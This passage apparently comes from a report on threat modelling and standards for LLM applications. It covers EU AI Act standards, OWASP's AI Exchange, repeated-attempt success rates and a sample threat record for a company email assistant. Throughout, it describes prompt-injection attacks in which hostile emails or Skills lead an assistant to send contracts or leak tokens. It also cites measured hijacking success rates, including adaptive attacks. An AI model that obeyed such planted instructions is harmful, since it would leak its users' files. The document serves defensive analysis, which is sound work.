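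CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. Under an exceptional measure described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a draft that national bodies have approved at the comment stage, and defer any comments to the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, the standard could be published unchanged even if a national body had good reason to ask for more than a page on LLMs.

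Some high-risk systems can also satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital elements. But the standards for that law are new as well. The first appeared on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

Under the new dates, a provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same system without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. A tool for ranking CVs that went on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 15 for years, while attackers kept improving their hidden instructions. It is unclear whether an update to a rented model would count as a significant change to the tool's design.

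### How a volunteer project feeds the standard

Some of the material behind these standards comes from OWASP's AI Exchange, a free online guide to AI threats and controls. Rob van der Veer of the consultancy Software Improvement Group founded it in 2022, and more than 70 selected experts write it. According to OWASP, the project had contributed 50 pages to the AI Act standards and 70 to ISO/IEC 27090 by 2025 through its official liaison with the standards bodies. EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of the AI Act work.

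The arrangement lets security specialists contribute to the guide without joining a national committee, and lets the writers revise it whenever a new attack appears. The writers have also given up copyright, so drafters of standards can copy any passage, which makes it easier for different standards to use the same terms. prEN 18282, for instance, adapts its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

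But shared origins make agreement between standards less informative. If ISO and CEN-CENELEC describe an attack the same way, they may both have started from the same volunteers' text. OWASP writes that the Exchange "represents the consensus on AI security and privacy", which is hard to accept when OWASP's own projects use different names for the same hostile email. The Exchange chooses its writers, some of whom work for vendors, and its founder helps edit a standard based partly on its contributions. Van der Veer's election and the national bodies' review are safeguards, though the review is weaker when comments are deferred to a later version.

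Outsiders also can't easily tell how much influence the project has had. OWASP counts the pages it contributed but not how many the drafters kept, and the copyright waiver means nobody has to credit the source. On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). A published record of who proposed each clause would help outsiders judge this influence, which matters because a harmonised standard has legal effects that an ordinary OWASP guide doesn't.

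The company with the email assistant can use the Exchange now, whether or not Article 15 ever applies to it. The Exchange has a separate overview of threats and controls for organisations that use a generative model without training or fine-tuning it. In the risk analysis, the company first answers questions that narrow down which attacks apply, and later checks which risks its suppliers are responsible for. The Exchange is free, while DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft standard.

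## What a shared threat-modelling framework would need

The company with the email assistant can get plenty of free advice on threats from the AI Exchange and similar guides, but it has no agreed way to record its own analysis so that a customer, supplier or assessor could check it. The failures and disagreements so far suggest that a shared framework would have to provide nine things.

| Requirement | Case that shows the need |
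|---|---|
| A way to draw prompts, retrieved text, memory and tools | The first diagram of the email assistant had no trust boundary between the inbox and the prompt |
| Shared terms with stable identifiers | The same hostile email has two names at OWASP and others at NIST and MITRE |
| A stated attacker and a list of untrusted inputs | ETSI's standard lets Alder trust its inbox without writing down which attackers it has assumed |
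| A division of duties between provider, developer and deployer | Three organisations each left the hostile email for another to stop |
| Severity that reflects chance | Under CVSS, scorers can defend both "low" and "high" complexity for an injection that works only sometimes |
| Links from each threat to a test and a control | With OWASP's crosswalk, a company that only logs tool calls can claim a control for excessive agency |
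| Room for harm without an attacker | Neither STRIDE nor ATLAS would reveal that the assistant had misread a supplier's price |
| A rule for updating | ETSI recommends "regular" reviews but gives no interval, and providers can change a model unannounced |
| Evidence an outsider can check | Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of 30 agents |

Parts of a shared framework already exist. For example, ETSI's standard includes a duty to pass on unresolved threats, and PHANTOM-B covers harm that occurs without an attacker. But a small company would have to find these parts and combine them itself.

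### What to draw and whom to distrust

An ordinary data flow diagram can show an LLM system if the team knows what to put on it. Microsoft lists what a team should find out first: how the software assembles prompts and memory, which outside sources it reads, which tools the model can call, whether it acts without being asked, and what enforces human approval. The email assistant's diagram needs separate arrows from the employee, the inbox, document search and memory into the prompt-assembly code, and another from the model's output to the send-mail tool. Each arrow needs a label showing how far the company trusts its contents. If the assistant saves a note while a stranger's message is in the prompt, the note should keep the stranger's label, or hostile text will become trusted by being stored.

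*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a threat model of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, describes attackers compactly. For each of its 48 threats, it lists the actor, the part of the system they attack, the capability they need, the type of deployment and the goal. It counts a threat only if that type of deployment exposes the part under attack. The entry for the hostile email would be "a stranger; the inbox; can send messages and read replies; one agent with a send-mail tool; wants a contract". If Anthropic had published such entries for its desktop extensions, LayerX could have checked whether text in a calendar event was in scope before filing its report.

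The framework would also need to record when these assumptions were made. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used to study mostly attackers who could inspect a model on its own, but have shifted towards studying attackers who can only send text to a working agent. A company that relied on the older studies could have concluded that the attacks were impractical.

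The framework should name, for each threat, one organisation that must prevent it and another that must be told if prevention fails. A shared format can't make a provider accept a duty, which takes a contract or a standard such as ETSI's. But if nobody is listed as responsible for stopping hostile emails, the buyer would at least have a reason to ask who is.

### Common names, and what they leave unsettled

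The best evidence on naming comes from agent Skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to an agent. Several companies sell or publish scanners that look for dangerous Skills. *Skill or Threat?* (Gao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a Skill for voice messages that passes an access token to a script as part of a command. One scanner rated this a high-severity credential problem and blocked the Skill. Another reported missing user warnings, rated them medium severity and passed the Skill. Two more passed it without mentioning the token.

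To compare such reports, the researchers sorted the scanners' categories by source (where the hostile influence enters), mechanism (how it works) and target (what harm it aims at or causes). Recording these in separate fields would help with OWASP's incident counts, where an email that leaks invoices could count as either prompt injection or disclosure. The email would be listed as prompt injection under mechanism and disclosure under target.

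The scanners still disagreed after this translation. Across 386 Skills from public marketplaces, 79.9% of the Skill-mechanism pairs appeared in only one of four scanners' reports. For 317 Skills that a benchmark labels malicious, the figure was 82.4% with three scanners. Some of this disagreement is by design, because the scanners look for different things, but the results suggest that shared names will expose many more disagreements than they resolve.

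No existing set of identifiers is enough by itself. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matched OWASP's 2025 list to CWE, the catalogue of software weaknesses. Prompt injection matched five CWE entries, sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage shared one, and misinformation had none. A shared record should therefore have room for several identifiers and give the edition of each, because OWASP renumbers its list.

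### How repeated attempts change severity

If each hostile email independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* emails all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 1% and 100 emails, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Success rate per email | After 10 emails | After 100 emails | After 1,000 emails |
|---|---|---|---|
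| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The company can also work backwards from a target. To keep the chance of any attack succeeding across 1,000 hostile emails below 5%, it must keep the success rate per email below about one in 19,500. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 independent test emails without a single successful attack, which no small company will run. This is a strong reason to limit what the assistant can do when it follows an attacker's instructions.

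The formula is only a first estimate because real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Independent attempts at the same initial rate would have reached 38% within ten and 99% within 100. A likely reason for the difference is that some attacks work much more often than others. If half of all attacks work 2% of the time and the other half never work, the average success rate is 1%, but the chance of success within 100 tries is about 43%, compared with 63% for independent attempts, because repeating an attack that never works doesn't help. An alarm that blocks a sender after a few suspicious messages also lowers the chance.

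Attacks are more likely to succeed when attackers learn from their failures. In NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tested an agent that used a Claude model from 2024. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After they and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. A company that had used the 11% figure to calculate its risk would have badly underestimated it.

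An attack's success rate also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the setting, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

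Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. That limit wouldn't apply to an attack written for one company's email assistant, because the attacker isn't choosing at random from the same set of attacks.

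OWASP's AIVSS does include chance, but only crudely. *Beyond the Mandate* uses version 0.5, which calculates:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agent score) ÷ 2 × threat maturity × mitigation factor

The agent score is the sum of ten factors, including non-determinism, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. At a threat maturity of 0.97, the value for attacks that people have only demonstrated, non-determinism can add at most about half a point. It adds the same amount whether an attack works once in ten tries or once in ten thousand. A shared record would be more useful if it listed the measured success rate and the impact separately instead of combining them into one score. The impact needs its own entry because, as NIST points out, an average success rate gives equal weight to sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files.

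### From a threat to a test and a control

A shared framework would need to link each threat to a control and to a test that can be run before and after the control is added, to show what it achieved. In one experiment in *STRIDE-AI* (2026), a malicious email got a small open model to grant administrator privileges and dump a database of users. Wrapping the email in tags that marked it as data reduced the success rate for indirect injection from 75% to 10%. The control helped in that test, but at a 10% success rate, an attacker with ten independent tries would still have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

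Repeating a test isn't always informative. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) ran every scenario ten times and got identical counts each time because its artificial targets always responded the same way. It then reworded the attacks to introduce variation. A company that sends its assistant the same hostile email ten times could be similarly misled, so it should vary the wording too.

The team should also record how much a control reduces the system's usefulness. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* reports that strict limits on an agent's actions can triple its running cost, or make the agent refuse so early that it is useless for complex tasks. The company could measure how many genuine supplier messages the email assistant still answers correctly.

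The same scheme can cover harm without an attacker if the team first decides what the system must never do, as Microsoft advises. For example, the rule "Never accept an order at a price that differs from the quotation" covers both a price that the assistant misread and one that a stranger forged. One check in ordinary code can enforce the rule in both cases, so the security team doesn't need to decide whether hallucination is a security problem.

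The updating rule follows partly from NIST's proof that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive attacker. The company should rerun its tests about once a month, after each new version of the model, and whenever the prompt, tools, permissions or data sources change. A shared framework could supply new attacks for these tests. NIST helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents, far more than one company could produce.

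### Whether different analysts find the same threats

Outsiders could rely more on a threat model if another team using the same method would reach roughly the same result. Older experiments with STRIDE suggest that this often doesn't happen.

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, gave two teams of car-industry experts the same system to analyse, a phone app that updates a vehicle's software. One team used ordinary STRIDE and found 12 correct threats. The other used a variant that starts with the most important assets and found 13. Both teams found only six of the 19 distinct threats. They agreed more on high-priority threats, where the second team found all four that the first team had found, plus four more. With one team per variant, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the method rather than the people.

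In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 master's students, mostly in pairs, to analyse a home monitoring system. Some teams examined each element of the system diagram, and others examined each interaction between elements. The element teams found 5.3 correct threats on average and the interaction teams 5.9, but individual teams within each group found between none and ten. On average, fewer than half of the threats a team listed were correct. In the original experiment, with 110 students, the element method had come out slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. For beginners, the choice between these two variants therefore seems to matter much less than who is in the team. The study did not measure how many threats the teams had in common.

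Comparable experiments on AI systems are harder to find. In a small user study in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024), the four participants with a data-science background found every threat that experts considered relevant. This is encouraging, but a software tool guided the participants, and they still had to discard less relevant threats. *STRIDE-AI* states that its scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement, and it reports no study with several assessors.

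Automation may not make the results more consistent. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave the same security survey to six human experts and to LLMs playing experts. The humans' answers varied widely. Answers from repeated runs of the same model overlapped only partly, and the models' answers had little in common with the humans'. Although the study tested a survey rather than threat modelling, an LLM asked twice to list the threats to a company's email assistant may also give different answers.

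A framework should therefore make it easy to combine analysts' findings rather than depend on analysts agreeing. In the car-industry study, either team would have raised its total by about half by adding the other team's list.

### How CVE and ATT&CK became common currency

In the 1990s, each security tool used its own name for a flaw, so a buyer couldn't tell whether two tools had found the same thing. Today's Skill scanners have a similar problem. In 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list, and MITRE opened CVE later that year with 321 entries. Each CVE number identified only the flaw, so competing vendors could adopt the numbers and keep their own detection methods. Customers could then compare products, and public databases could attach scores and fixes to the numbers.

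ATT&CK spread in a similar way. MITRE began it in 2013 for its own exercises, published it in 2015, and from 2018 used it to evaluate commercial security products. Once buyers could see the results, vendors had a reason to describe their products in ATT&CK's terms.

Both were free, started small and came from an organisation that didn't sell competing products. A shared threat-model record could copy all of this, but a good threat model reveals much more about a company's weaknesses than a CVE number does. Companies would therefore probably share the full record only under contract and publish a summary at most.

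### A one-page record for the email assistant

The record below meets the nine requirements for the email assistant. All its test results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Email assistant, version 3, with a rented model. Record of 5 December 2026, owned by the head of IT |
| Diagram | Trust boundaries between the prompt and the inbox, document search and memory, and between the model and the send-mail tool |
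| Untrusted inputs | All outside mail, including from known contacts; attachments; files that outsiders wrote; notes saved while any of these were in the prompt |
| Attackers | Anyone who can send 100 emails and read the replies; an employee with an ordinary account. Not covered: someone who controls the provider's servers |
| Never do | Send a file outside without approval; accept an order at a price that differs from the quotation |
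| Duties | Provider: announce model changes and unresolved weaknesses. Company, as developer: prompt assembly, permissions, approval screen. Company, as deployer: training approvers, watching alarms |
| Review | After any change to the model, prompt, tools, permissions or data sources; after a relevant new attack; at least monthly |
| Evidence | Test emails, raw outputs, model version and dates, kept for a customer's assessor to rerun |

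| Threat | Names elsewhere | Impact and chance | Control | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes it try to send a contract outside | ATLAS AML.T0051.001; NISTAML.015 (2025); OWASP LLM list 2026, entry 1 | High; 1% per email | Code holds every outside attachment for approval | 100 hostile emails, four runs each: 4 attempts, all held |
| An employee approves the attempt without reading it | OWASP agentic list: human-agent trust exploitation | High; 15% per attempt | The screen shows the real recipient and file | 20 staged requests: employees approved 3 |
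| A stranger becomes a known contact and gets files without approval | None | High; worked every time | The company removed the exception for known contacts | Write, get a reply, ask for a file: now held |
| It accepts an order at a misread price | OWASP LLM list 2026, entry 7 | Medium; 1 in 150 orders | Code compares the price with the quotation | 300 old orders: 2 misread, both stopped |

The first two rows show why the rates are worth recording. If the two rates are independent, a hostile email gets a contract out 1% × 15% = 0.15% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 100 such emails succeeds is about 14%. The company may decide that this is too high and stop the assistant from attaching files to outside mail. The samples are small, particularly the 20 staged requests, but a customer can see that and ask for larger ones.

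The third threat has no identifier because the fault is specific to this company's design. A framework that accepted only threats numbered by ATLAS or NIST would exclude it. Alder could still fill in this form badly, but it would have to leave its inbox off the list of untrusted inputs, and a buyer comparing Alder's record with Birch's would probably notice the omission.

Software may soon be able to exchange such records. CycloneDX is a format for listing a product's components, and its current edition, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), covers machine-learning models. In a proposal on GitHub, contributors said that users could only link to a threat model or embed it as a block of data. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* says the new version will add trust boundaries, data flows, assumptions and controls, whether the team used STRIDE, PASTA,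 MAESTRO or another method. Each claim would include who made it, when, by what technique and with what confidence. A supplier and an independent assessor could record conflicting conclusions in the same file. OWASP planned to release the version this autumn and expected the standards body Ecma to approve it in December. These are the developers' promises, and the format will matter only if buyers ask for it.

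### The case against standardising now

A good reason to delay a standard is that LLM systems are still changing quickly, and it could lock in the wrong description of them. A committee that settled on a diagram in early 2024 might well have left out memory and tool servers, which now matter a great deal. Microsoft argues that security policies have to keep changing through close work with engineers, because AI brings new risks that lack decades of tested practice.

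Microsoft also worries about engineers treating security as "compliance overhead", and a form can encourage that. In Mbaka and Tuma's experiment, one team listed 70 threats, of which 63 were wrong, and many of those had no proper explanation. The experts in the car-industry study also had a template, and one team wrote "The phone can be hacked" without working out how. The US agency CISA and 17 other organisations recently raised the minimum contents of a component list from seven fields to 17, but TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that the guidance has no way to detect an omission. A threat model could likewise have every field filled in and still leave out an essential input.

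Systems also vary too much for one list of threats. Many of the threats in *Beyond the Mandate* concern signed payment instructions, which the email assistant doesn't use. Even within one protocol, reusing an old payment authorisation scores 6.3 with one agent and 6.7 with several, because several agents can use the authorisation at once. A hospital, a bank and a company that only wants an email assistant could reasonably need different methods as well as different controls.

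These are strong objections to a compulsory method but weaker objections to a common record. Birch can use PASTA and Alder can use STRIDE, and both can still record their attackers, untrusted inputs, tests and results in the same fields. If a new kind of component appears, its developers can add it to the diagram without changing how anyone searches for threats. The fields could become outdated, so a standards body should require only a few and let industries add their own.

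The reply works less well against box-ticking, because a common format makes poor analysis easier to spot but doesn't improve it. The test results are the best protection. Alder can easily write "prompt injection: low", but if a customer sent a test email and got a reply with a contract attached, Alder would find that much harder to explain away. Customers would have to be willing to send that email, and small ones may lack the time or skill. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 studies and lists a standardised evaluation framework among the directions for future research. Until one exists, two companies could fill in the same field with results from tests of very different difficulty.
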